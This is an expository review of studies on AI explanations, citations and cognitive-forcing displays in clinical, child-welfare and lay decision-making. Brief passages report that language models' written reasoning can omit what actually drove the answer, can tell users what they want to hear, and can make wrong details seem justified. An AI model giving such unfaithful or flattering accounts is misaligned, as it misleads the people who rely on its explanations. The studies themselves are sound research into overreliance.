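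The 23 participants included doctors, nurses and pharmacists. They judged ten invented patients, the first five with only the score and recommendation and the last five with an explanation too. One part was a SHAP chart. The other placed the patient among everyone in the training data and showed what had happened to those people, including some who had died after receiving a low score.

CORONET wrongly recommended discharge for one patient in each half of the study. Both patients needed admission for emergencies caused by their cancer treatment, which the model was not built to detect. Fifteen of the 23 participants wrongly discharged the patient shown without an explanation, and 11 wrongly discharged the one shown with an explanation. These were different patients, so the explanation may not have caused the improvement. The SHAP chart could show which inputs had affected the COVID-19 score,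 but not that the score left out the reason for admission.

Response times suggest that explanations affected agreement and disagreement differently. When participants agreed with the tool, they took a median of 38 seconds with an explanation and 48 without. When they disagreed, they took 84 seconds with an explanation and 61 without, though this difference could be due to chance.

Wysocki and colleagues warn that the faster agreement may reflect confirmation bias, with people noticing only the reasons that support what they already think. They suggest the slower disagreement could reflect more careful thought. Both readings are plausible, but participants always saw the explained cases last, so practice could account for the faster agreement. Someone who disagrees may also need extra time just to make sense of the chart.

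The main benefit participants reported was in ambiguous cases. Twelve (52%) found the tool more helpful with explanations when they were unsure what to do, while 22% found it less helpful. The change fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers did not measure whether explanations led to better decisions in these cases.

The evidence for less experienced staff is weaker still. Three of the 12 rated their knowledge of managing COVID-19 patients only 2 out of 7, and Wysocki and colleagues suggest that explanations could teach such staff something new. That is reasonable, because a beginner can learn more from a list of influential inputs than a specialist can. However, people with less expertise also found the tool more helpful when it gave no explanation, and the experiment did not test whether anyone learned anything.

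Explanations did little to help participants understand CORONET's mistakes. Thirteen of the 23 reported no change in their understanding of when and why it made wrong recommendations, and 17% said they understood this less well. Before the experiment, 22 participants had wanted to know how uncertain a recommendation was, which CORONET did not report, and 20 had wanted to know which inputs contributed to the recommendation.

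### Explanations in clinical vocabulary

One response to the mismatch is to rewrite the model's explanations in language clinicians use. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, describe an earlier study of 63 surgeons and physicians who prescribed blood products before operations. Explanations in formats designed for clinicians scored higher for acceptance, trust and usability than raw SHAP charts.

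For example, a SHAP chart might give haemoglobin a value of +0.31, while a clinical version might describe the patient's haemoglobin as low for an operation likely to cause heavy bleeding. The clinical version is easier to compare with medical knowledge, but its higher scores don't show whether surgeons rejected more bad advice.

Translation can also mean presenting measurements in familiar terms. Participants in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* suggested adding normal ranges to the charts, and one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Kelly and colleagues interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic about a model that uses patients' questionnaires to predict which of four treatments they need. The psychologists found the model's explanations easier to interpret when the display grouped them into scores resembling the questionnaire totals they already used.

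The psychologists also valued seeing the model's uncertainty and the evidence for and against each prediction, which matched how they reasoned about patients. Seeing the evidence against a prediction may help more than better wording, if the model has the relevant inputs. Even so, the psychologists would rely on the model only for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, and only with safeguards such as a flag for suicide risk.

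Designers can build clinical vocabulary into the model instead of adding it afterwards. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, used a concept bottleneck model for skin disease. It works in two steps:

1. The model estimates whether each of 22 clinical features, such as plaque or scale, is present in the photograph.
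2. It uses only those estimates to predict whether the condition is malignant.

A dermatologist who disagrees with the model about a feature, such as whether the skin is scaly, can move a slider to correct it and see whether the prediction changes. A SHAP chart does not let her do this.

Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology used the model to judge ten images each. Seven moved sliders, making 93 changes in total. In a second experiment, 104 lay people played blackjack with advice from a similar model. Furby and colleagues conclude that concepts made the models easier to interpret and led people to agree with the models more, but did not significantly improve accuracy. All the dermatology participants saw the concepts, so only the blackjack experiment could test concepts against no explanation. The skin model was right on only 70% of the images, so agreeing with it more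 often would not necessarily help an expert.

### Radiologists who investigated for themselves

Some professionals make good use of software that gives no reasons. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) draws on more than 500 hours of observation over ten months in three departments of a large American hospital. The 40 radiologists studied there diagnosed lung cancer and breast cancer and assessed bone age. None of the three AI tools explained its results, which often differed from the radiologists' first opinions. One radiologist asked how the lung tool knew "that this is a nodule, but this isn't".

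Only the radiologists diagnosing lung cancer regularly used the AI's results in their final judgments. They first searched the CT scan themselves for nodules, small spots that may be cancer, and then opened the AI's results, which circled suspicious places. When a circle surprised them, they zoomed in, scrolled through neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. One radiologist who had missed three marked spots examined each, accepted two as nodules and rejected the third.

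In the other two departments, radiologists mostly ignored the AI or accepted its results without much reflection. Lebovitz and colleagues note that radiologists could analyze some types of image further than others. A CT scan, for example, has many slices and settings to explore.

This suggests a way around the dilemma of familiar and strange reasons. As with the annotated brain scans, the lung radiologists could check a mark against the scan itself, whether or not the AI's reasoning was plausible. The doctors prescribing for sepsis had no similar way to check the advice, because looking at the case again would not have revealed the correct dose.

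Investigating each mark took extra time in an already overstretched department, though the radiologists thought it worthwhile. The study describes how they worked and how confident they felt, but it does not establish that their final diagnoses were more accurate than those in the other departments.

### Screening calls about children

Outside medicine, a model may predict something different from what the professional has to decide. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns hundreds of items from public records into a risk score. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the score is meant to help when the call itself leaves the risk unclear.

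Through interviews and observation, researchers found that staff focused on whether a child was safe in the short term, while the model predicted indirect signs of risk much further ahead. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that the designers intended the model's predictions to complement the staff's assessments, but that staff were unsure how to combine them.

A worker who screens calls about children needs to know what a risk score predicts and when it should affect her decision. Suppose a neighbour calls because a toddler is alone in a flat tonight, and the family has no history in the county's records. The score could be low, and an explanation could accurately attribute that to the absence of earlier reports. But the score is a long-term prediction, and a better explanation of it wouldn't help her decide whether the child is in danger now.

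Child welfare screeners also had practical objections to explanations. In *Sibyl* (2021), researchers showed them several displays explaining a model's output. The screeners thought some, including a page on the importance of each input, contained too much information to use while making a decision. They thought certain displays would be more useful for training or for supervisors reviewing past decisions.

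The child welfare screeners were especially worried about a display of similar past cases, because their profession discourages judging one family by what happened to another. They said such comparisons could lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. For instance, if screeners investigate a family because similar families lost custody of their children, the closer scrutiny could make the same outcome more likely. A radiologist comparing a lung scan with earlier confirmed cases has less reason to worry, because the comparison can't change what is in the patient's lung.

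Staff at another agency discussed calls as a group, using a score that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. *Better Together?* (2025) describes meetings in which staff heard the full account of a call read aloud before one of them, usually the supervisor, looked up each child's score. The team then talked until everyone agreed on a response. Staff had practised with examples beforehand so that they would not decide on the score alone.

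## Explanations and citations written by language models

A language model can write its reasons in the words a physician would use, which removes one complaint about charts of feature scores. For the woman with the hazy lung, it might write: "The patient is 70 and short of breath, with a raised white-cell count and a hazy area at the base of the right lung. These findings are typical of pneumonia." Every finding is real, and a physician can read the explanation in seconds. But it leaves out the enlarged heart and the steroids, and nothing in its wording would prompt the physician to look for them.

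### Reasons that fit any answer

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes three ways to produce written explanations. A model can choose an answer and then explain it, write the explanation first and base the answer on it, or learn to produce both together. In the first case, the explanation will usually support the answer whether or not the answer is right. The skin study by Xu and colleagues worked this way, with GPT-4V explaining diagnoses that another model had made.

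A model's written reasoning can leave out what produced its answer, even when the model writes the reasoning first, which seems safer because the answer could then depend on it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review experiments in which this happened frequently. They also used GPT-4o to classify recent papers that use such reasoning, and estimate that 14 of the 35 medical papers among them treated it as a way of seeing how the model works.

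There are general reasons to doubt a model's explanations of its own predictions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation may change the prediction. The model may also write what the user seems to want to hear.

Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the input. If adding the steroids to the woman's record changes the model's answer from pneumonia to heart failure, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the steroids. Critics object that such tests only show whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other. Nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly to check whether an explanation matches it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also found that training a model to do better on one test of this kind did not consistently improve its results on others.

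A physician can sometimes use an explanation even if it is unfaithful. If the model writes that the woman's heart is a normal size, the physician can look at the X-ray and see that it isn't, regardless of how the model produced that sentence. For the physician, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation contains claims she can check, and whether she checks them.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

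Written explanations are easier to check in some tasks than in others. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In one, 100 university students chose the picture that completed a pattern of shapes. In the other, another 80 students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right about six times out of ten in both experiments. Different groups saw different kinds of support, including written explanations and the probability the model assigned to each possible answer.

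The researchers posted a first version of the paper in April 2026 under the title *The Persuasion Paradox*. It reported that students solving the visual puzzles recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors when they saw written explanations and 37.5% when they saw probabilities, and called this difference statistically significant. It also gave the same test statistic for error recovery and for accuracy, which suggests a reporting mistake.

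The August 2026 revision has a new title and a more cautious conclusion. Students still recovered from the fewest errors with explanations and the most with probabilities, but the differences across conditions were not statistically significant (p = .055). The percentages match 13 out of 80 decisions with explanations and 30 out of 80 with probabilities, which would mean 20 students per group with four wrong predictions each. The gap of 21 percentage points could well be real, but the groups are too small to establish it.

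The order was different for the logic questions. Students who saw explanations from a language model were the most accurate and recovered from the most errors, ahead of students who saw probabilities or explanations written by experts. Probabilities gave little warning because the model often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that whether explanations help depends on the form of the task. A student reading an explanation of a visual puzzle has to translate sentences back into shapes and positions. With a logic question, both the argument and the explanation are text, so she can compare them directly. But the two experiments also differed in the model, the quality of the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities, so the results can't show which difference mattered. Bansal and colleagues also used law school questions in their 2021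 experiment and found that explanations made people accept more answers, right or wrong. Written explanations therefore don't always help with logic questions.

A third experiment separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Twenty-seven students first solved each visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's prediction, and finally saw an explanation, which was either written or a heat map. The prediction made them more accurate, but the explanation then raised only their confidence. When a student had first disagreed with a wrong prediction, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. The experiment was small, and students did not complete every puzzle because each half stopped after four disagreements.

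Students who were confident at the start were also less likely to adopt the AI's answer when they disagreed with it. They adopted it in 81.8% of disagreements when their initial confidence was lowest and in 35.9% when it was highest.

### Showing the evidence itself

Designers can show users the source material for an answer instead of, or as well as, an explanation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared these options in a task where the source contained the correct answer. People checked details, such as where a study took place and what it found, that a language model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The researchers deliberately made about 30% of the details wrong.

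One group had the whole article. A second had the three paragraphs that a standard search method matched most closely to the extracted detail. A third had an explanation from a language model instructed to justify the detail. When the detail was wrong, the model sometimes explained why, and the researchers kept those explanations in.

People were faster with either the paragraphs or the explanations than with the whole article. With the paragraphs, they judged the details about as accurately as people who had the whole article. With the explanations, they accepted more details and caught fewer errors. There was some preliminary evidence that this problem was worse for complex answers, such as a list of recommendations.

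One of the wrong details placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. A reader can reject it after reading one paragraph that names the Scottish location. But a model's explanation can describe the article so that the wrong detail seems reasonable, and the reader then has to judge that summary without seeing the sentence that gives the location.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations alongside the evidence behind an AI's verdicts. In the study, 208 crowd workers assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For every claim, they saw the AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two boxes that opened to show the documents it had used as evidence. One group had no further explanation. Another saw written reasons for the verdict, and a third saw written reasons for the AI's certainty or doubt, such as a conflict between the two documents. Participants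 then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 37.3 | 36.6 | 39.3 |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. All three groups distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones about equally well. But people given written explanations were much less likely to open all the evidence. They seem to have read the explanation instead of some of the evidence, and this did not measurably reduce their accuracy in this experiment.

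The harm might be greater in other settings. Half of the AI's verdicts in this study were wrong, so participants had reason to stay alert, and they could choose "do more research" without having to do any. A physician whose assistant is right nine times out of ten has less reason to check the evidence, and more research would delay her next patient. The explanations also quoted the evidence directly, which made it easier to compare the two. In the study by Irons and colleagues, the explanations came without the source text beside them, which may be why they did more harm.

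Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helps people judge an AI's output. Participants named evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else (67.8% of the time), but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. In early trials of the task, people who had to say whether a claim was true often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to make them pay attention to the AI.

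Participants also wanted to know the sources of the evidence, which the researchers had withheld. Some guessed the source from the writing style, and some trusted a document more because it contained statistics.

### Physicians who rated the citations

Chanda and colleagues tested citations on doctors, using an assistant called CORA that answers questions about skin disease. CORA works in four steps:

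1. A language model plans a search of clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook.
2. It judges whether the passages found are sufficient, and searches again if they are not, up to three rounds in total.
3. A ranking program selects the ten most relevant passages.
4. A second language model chooses an answer from these passages and lists the ones it used.

The 46 physicians worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and gave a final answer. CORA gave no argument connecting the passages to its answer.

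Over the 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so there was no complementary performance, and the physicians would have scored higher by always copying CORA.

The study had no group that reconsidered the questions without CORA, so some of the gain could come from a second look. This effect appears to have been small. In 44 decisions, the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, and the physician did not reach the right answer in any of them. Those questions may simply have been hard, but CORA had supplied the right answer in all 110 cases where a physician corrected a wrong answer.

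The next table shows RAIR and RSR, the two fractions for disagreements, for all the relevant decisions and then separately by whether the physician judged at least one citation supportive.

| | All | A citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice (RAIR) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer (RSR) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

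Overall, the share of right advice the physicians adopted and the share of their own right answers they kept when the advice was wrong add up to about 129%. The sum would be 100% for someone who can't tell right advice from wrong, so these physicians were not deferring blindly. But when they judged a citation supportive, the sum was only about 112%. They adopted 77% of the right advice and kept 8 of their 23 right answers (35%) when the advice was wrong.

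Reading the citations did give physicians some information about whether CORA was right. In the 219 decisions where only the physician or only CORA was right, physicians found a supportive citation in 71% of the cases where CORA was right and 48% of those where it was wrong. CORA was right in 171 of the 219 decisions (78%) overall, in 84% of the decisions where the physician found a supportive citation, and in 67% of those where the physician found none.

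Physicians' behaviour changed far more than these chances did. They took CORA's right answer or gave up their own right one in 75% of cases with a supportive citation and 25% of cases without one. So they trusted supportive citations too much when CORA was wrong. They also treated a missing citation as a reason to reject the advice, even though CORA was right in two-thirds of those disagreements. In 33 of 50 such cases, they failed to adopt the correct answer.

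Chanda and colleagues call the first of these problems grounding miscalibration, meaning that evidence seems to support an answer more than it does. They think a passage about the right disease or drug can look like support without containing the fact that makes the answer correct. In their view, such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer seem verifiable to the physician.

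The study can't show that supportive citations caused physicians to change their minds, because the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations. Each physician rated the passages herself after seeing CORA's answer, and one who already doubted her own answer may have been more inclined to see support for a different one. She may also have felt bound to act on a passage she had just marked as supportive. The groups for RSR are very small, at 23 and 25 decisions, although their 95% confidence intervals (17.2% to 52.6% and 79.2% to 100%) do not overlap.

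Ordinary use would differ from the study in several ways. The physicians had to rate every citation before they could continue, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. They did not see the names of the guidelines or the textbook, and seeing them might have made them trust a passage more. The researchers also used only questions for which CORA had classified its passages as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. Citations are probably worse when the library contains little relevant material.

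A better test would vary the answers and the citations separately. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them, or only match the topic, and with no passages at all.

### Matching a passage and settling a case

People may not open citations unless an experiment requires them to. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people who saw a language model's answer without an explanation or sources agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers and 67.2% of right ones. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so these rates don't apply to questions in general. Warren and colleagues report that people in the same study relied less on wrong answers when the response listed sources, yet opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. In an earlier study of health questions, people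 opened a source about 7% of the time.

Few people read the sources, so the sources can't have helped mainly by letting people check the answer. Seeing a list of sources may make people more thoughtful, or they may recognise a reliable website and judge the answer by its name. The name is a poor guide if the citations are bad. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised people's trust in a language model's answers even when the experimenters had chosen the citations at random.

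People are more likely to read evidence when it is placed next to the answer, because checking a passage on the same screen takes less effort than following a link to a 60-page guideline. Nearly everyone in the fact-checking study opened at least some of the evidence, perhaps because they could do so with one click and without leaving the page.

But a user who reads the passage may still check the wrong thing. In the study of news articles, users only had to find out whether the text contained the detail, and a matching sentence confirmed it. A physician reading a medical guideline has to decide whether the passage says what the software claims. Because the guideline describes patients in general, the physician then has to decide whether it applies to this patient and rules out the alternatives.

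A citation for the woman with heart failure could pass the first check and fail the second. Suppose the assistant cites a guideline stating that shortness of breath, a high white-cell count and a hazy area on the X-ray suggest pneumonia. The passage is real, it matches her findings, and most physicians would rate it as supportive. The physician needs a passage about heart failure or a second look at the X-ray to see the mistake. A tool that searches for text resembling its answer, as the one in the news study did, would mostly return more passages about pneumonia.

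## Displays designed to make the user think first

In the X-ray example, the physician might well correct the diagnosis if she looked at the film again, but neither a heat map nor a citation makes her do so. Designers can instead use cognitive forcing, which means making users think before they can accept advice. The software might wait half a minute before showing its answer, ask the physician for her own diagnosis first, or ask her a question about the patient.

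The idea comes from medicine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, give checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and instructions to rule out an alternative as examples. They cite evidence that such measures, applied at the moment of decision, improve diagnosis more than teaching clinicians about bias does. They also argue that people rarely examine each explanation from a decision aid, because that takes effort, and instead act on a general idea of how competent the system is. If so, better explanations will do little unless something makes people read them.

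### Three ways to slow a decision down

Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people recruited online. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a replacement that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so a guess had a 10% chance of finding the right ingredient and a 1% chance of getting both choices right.

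The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right for 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing something else. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave the carbohydrates saved and similarity in flavour for each suggested replacement. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could notice that an ingredient was missing, such as the bread, just as they could notice that the heart was unmarked on the X-ray.

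Some people saw the advice and explanation at once, in some cases with the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Others had no AI. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

- On demand: the advice appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- Update: the person gave an answer, then saw the advice and could change the answer.
- Wait: a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

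Each person used two designs, one after the other. The table shows the results for meals where the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| Got the whole swap right | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Displays that made people think first reduced overreliance on the aid's choice of ingredient by 16 percentage points, a substantial effect for such simple changes. But people using them still did much worse than those who had never seen the wrong advice. Overreliance on the whole swap fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

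Forcing also failed to raise overall accuracy. People found the main source of carbohydrates in 57% of meals with forcing and 56% without it. Without forcing, 8% of answers were right when the AI was wrong and 56% were right overall, which implies that roughly 72% were right when the AI was right. The same calculation gives about 67% with forcing. This five-point loss is uncertain because it is calculated from rounded averages, but it would cancel most of the gain from rejecting wrong advice. People may have rejected more wrong advice partly because they rejected more advice in general.

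The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Buçinca and colleagues expected the wait to help because people would form their own idea during the 30 seconds and then check the explanation against it. The experiment can't show whether people did this, or whether waiting works better than clicking a button.

### Ratings and motivation

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the displays that gave advice immediately (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but these differences could be due to chance. They found the task about equally difficult with both kinds of display.

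The main evidence for a trade-off between effectiveness and popularity is correlational. People did better on meals with wrong advice when they trusted and liked the system less and found the task harder. The forcing designs may have caused both the better answers and the lower ratings. But someone who distrusts a system for other reasons will also tend to check it more, so the correlations don't prove that an effective design has to be unpopular.

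The researchers also used a four-item questionnaire to measure need for cognition, a personality trait describing how much a person enjoys demanding thought. They then split participants into a high half and a low half. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of whole swaps that the high half got right from 2% to 11%. The low half's share rose from 3% to 6%, but this rise was not statistically significant.

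Buçinca and colleagues conclude that displays that force users to think mainly help people who already like to think, and could widen the gap between them and other people. The evidence is mixed. On the choice of ingredient, the two groups gained almost equally, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other does not show that the groups differ.

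The more motivated group also disliked forcing more than the less motivated group did. Their average trust was 3.56 with forcing and 3.89 without it, while the other group's ratings hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest giving stricter designs to less motivated people, who might benefit from them and accept them.

The researchers chose a task about food because judges and clinicians are difficult and expensive to recruit. They expect the results to apply to experts, who also use mental shortcuts. But an expert's shortcuts are often good, and a wait that helps a lay person notice missing bread may only delay a radiologist who saw the problem in two seconds.

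### One step or two

In a one-step workflow, the user sees the advice immediately, while in a two-step workflow she answers before seeing the advice and then makes a final decision. Buçinca and colleagues' update design is a two-step workflow, but their main results combine it with the other two forcing designs.

Spillner and colleagues compared the one-step and two-step workflows directly in their task about students at risk of dropping out. The two-step workflow increased overreliance, multiplying the odds of accepting wrong advice by about 1.6. Someone who would accept 40% of wrong advice with the one-step workflow would accept about 51% with the two-step one. The two-step sessions also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes against 13.8.

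The result surprised the researchers. Participants had nothing at stake, and a careless person in the two-step group could have kept her first answer, which would have made overreliance look lower. Instead, people who had already spent time on a case seemed more open to the AI's suggestion.

Explanations may have contributed to overreliance by making the AI seem more trustworthy. Among people who saw explanations, reported trust averaged 3.34 out of 5 with the two-step workflow and 3.09 with one step. Without explanations, it was almost the same in both (3.20 and 3.25). People who thought they knew enough about the subject also trusted the AI more with the two-step workflow. Spillner and colleagues suggest that these people saw the prediction and explanation as confirming their own reasoning. But the workflow's effect on overreliance did not depend on explanations, so trust explains at most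 part of it.

A difference in the errors could explain why the two experiments disagree. In the meal experiment, users could spot the mistake by looking at the photograph again. Spillner and colleagues chose the AI's errors at random, and their explanations could not reveal any weakness in the AI. A person who went back to the student's record would find three highlighted facts that supported the wrong prediction. If so, asking for a first answer helps when the case contains evidence against the advice and the user can recognise it. Neither experiment tested this directly.

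*Engaging with AI* provides more evidence that a first answer gives limited protection. In this experiment, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and finally with one of six kinds of additional support. The counts for the first two stages show how people used the suggestion on its own:

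| First answer | AI's suggestion | Decisions | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 481 | Changed to the right answer in 200 (42%) |
| Right | Wrong | 203 | Kept the right answer in 109 (54%) |

These percentages correspond to RAIR and RSR. They add up to about 95%, which is no better than switching at random, so committing to an answer did not make these participants able to tell good advice from bad. When the AI contradicted a correct answer, they gave it up nearly half the time.

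Spillner and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists were less likely to agree with an AI if they had assessed the images first. That is an improvement only if most of the advice they rejected was wrong. In the skin study, physicians deferred more when written advice came first, but the estimate was very imprecise. In the apartment study, pricing the apartments first removed the harm from the open formula, but the participants were lay people.

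Spillner and colleagues recommend the two-step workflow mainly for research, where it shows how people's judgments differ from the AI's, and suggest that one step may suit later use in practice. One online study with simulated errors is weak evidence for choosing one step in medicine. Asking for a first answer also records what the physician thought before the software influenced her, a benefit their experiment didn't measure. But a first answer would do little for the woman with heart failure if the physician also began with pneumonia, since the software would then only confirm it.

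### Explanations phrased as questions

The software can ask the user about one step in the argument instead of asking for a whole diagnosis. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2023) that compared explanations phrased as statements with the same explanations phrased as questions. For example, a statement that a patient has the flu because of a headache becomes a question about whether a headache means that the patient has the flu. People judged the logical validity of the information better when they saw the question.

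That skill is only part of making a diagnosis. If the software asked whether a hazy lung proves that a patient has pneumonia, any physician would say no, because other conditions also cause haze. But she would give the same answer if the patient did have pneumonia, so answering the question shows her that the argument is incomplete but doesn't help her decide which patients have been misdiagnosed.

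Fischer and colleagues want a broader range of questions. They propose a "reflection machine", a separate system or an added part of a decision aid that questions the user about the pending decision. Their ten types of question draw on Socratic teaching, which uses questions to uncover assumptions, and on a collection of people's questions about AI systems. Some types concern the data. A patient's record may show that she has had spinal surgery, for instance, but not when or where on the spine. Others concern the model's behaviour, such as whether its recommendation would change if a 48-year-old patient were over the cut-off age of 50. Other types concern alternatives to the recommendation, the user's own assumptions, and what the patient wants.

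For the woman with the hazy lung, a useful question might be, "Apart from pneumonia, what could cause this haze, and what else would the X-ray show if it did?" To answer it, the physician has to do what Dewey's physician did with typhoid. A physician who thinks of heart failure has a reason to check the size of the heart, even if the software has not detected that it is enlarged. Unlike the question about whether haze means pneumonia, this one leads to different findings in different patients.

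That last property matters because the software can build specific questions only from information it has. An orthopaedic expert who commented on the taxonomy pointed out that it is difficult to ask about something missing from the data. Fischer and colleagues answer that general questions, such as whether the user has considered all the relevant information, can fill this gap. But users can easily answer such a general question with a quick yes.

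The wording of the questions could also make a difference. In an earlier version of the taxonomy, Fischer and colleagues warn that users may treat yes-or-no questions as boxes to tick, and recommend open questions instead. A question can also lead the user towards a bad decision. If the software asked which antibiotic would suit this patient's pneumonia, the physician would think about treatment before settling the diagnosis. Fischer and colleagues advise designers to write questions with experts rather than leave the task to language models, whose questions could be irrelevant or unreliable.

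Nobody has yet shown that this set of questions improves decisions. In informal conversations of about 30 minutes each, an orthopaedic surgeon and an orthopaedic researcher thought the questions could help doctors re-examine their first assumptions, especially after a series of similar patients. Fischer and colleagues cite studies in which reflection improved diagnostic accuracy, but those studies tested reflection on a case, not questions about a machine's advice.

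### What happened when the AI asked questions

The experiment on planning meals for diabetes tested AI-generated questions alongside five other kinds of support. Only 18 people used each kind.

| Support | Change in engagement (p-value) | Ratings compared with text explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI's questions | 0.058 | Less easy and useful; less trust and comfort |
| User states own confidence and guesses the AI's | 0.006 | Less easy and useful; less trust and comfort |

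The evidence that questions increased engagement falls just short of the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05. Questions did not significantly improve accuracy either (p = 0.302), and neither did asking people to state their confidence (p = 0.674). Chen and colleagues say that both designs encouraged deeper reflection but may have reduced performance because they demanded more effort. The results are compatible with questions slightly improving performance, slightly reducing it or having no effect, so they don't establish a reduction.

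The evidence about trust is also unclear. The paper's text reports a significant fall in trust from the questions, but its results table lists the same figures for a display of past performance. The table's figures for the questions show a fall that is not significant (p = 0.100).

It is reasonable to expect good questions to reduce trust somewhat, since they are meant to make people doubt bad advice. This doubt is useful if people apply it mainly to bad advice, but the overall accuracy figures don't show which advice they doubted.

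### Evidence without a recommendation

Delays and questions are meant to make people examine the advice, but they leave it in place. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes removing the recommendation. He imagines two friends with equally good judgment. Bluster always says what to do and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are planning and gives evidence for and against it. When Miller described them during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But the audience only heard descriptions, and people may like the idea of Prudence more than the extra work involved.

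Miller calls software that behaves like Prudence "evaluative AI." He bases his case for it on how people make decisions. A physician with a breathless patient thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence for and against each, and settles on the one that fits best. An ordinary explanation adds a different task, working out why the software produced its output. Evaluative AI is meant to help only with finding the cause of the patient's symptoms.

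For the X-ray, it could work like this:

1. The physician enters pneumonia as a possible diagnosis.
2. The software lists the haze and the high white-cell count as evidence for it, and the enlarged heart as evidence against it. It notes that steroids can also raise the count.
3. She enters heart failure, and the software lists the evidence for and against that.
4. She compares the two and decides, or orders another test.

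The list does not give the doctor a diagnosis such as "pneumonia, 82%", so she cannot overrely on one. It shows her the enlarged heart even if she first suspected pneumonia, which is its main advantage over a heat map that marks only the haze. But the software has to detect the heart's size and take the steroids into account, and a model trained only to recognise pneumonia may do neither. The list can also influence her much as a recommendation would, because four items for pneumonia and one against it look like a verdict even if the designer did not intend one.

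Withholding the answer is a disadvantage when the software is better at the task than the user. In the skin study, the AI was usually right and the physicians were usually wrong on their own. A tool that only assessed their suggestions could not have supplied the diagnoses they failed to think of. Miller partly allows for this, because his tools can help users narrow the possibilities to a manageable set. A short list containing the right diagnosis might keep some of the benefit of the AI's accuracy, but users could rely too much on the list.

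Miller's paper argues for a design but does not test it. The closest evidence from experts is a study by Federico Cabitza and colleagues (2023), which gave physicians evidence for and against a decision. According to Fischer and colleagues, this approach did little to improve diagnostic accuracy, but physicians valued the chance to reflect and were more confident in their final decisions. The extra confidence may not be a benefit, because a physician who becomes more confident without being more accurate has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

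Experts won't necessarily use the material either. Miller describes a study in which expert board-game players had an AI assistant. Many did not really engage with its recommendations, or with the explanations when the researchers added them. Because the assistant gave recommendations, the study doesn't test evaluative AI, but it suggests that experts may also ignore a list of evidence unless they want help with the decision.

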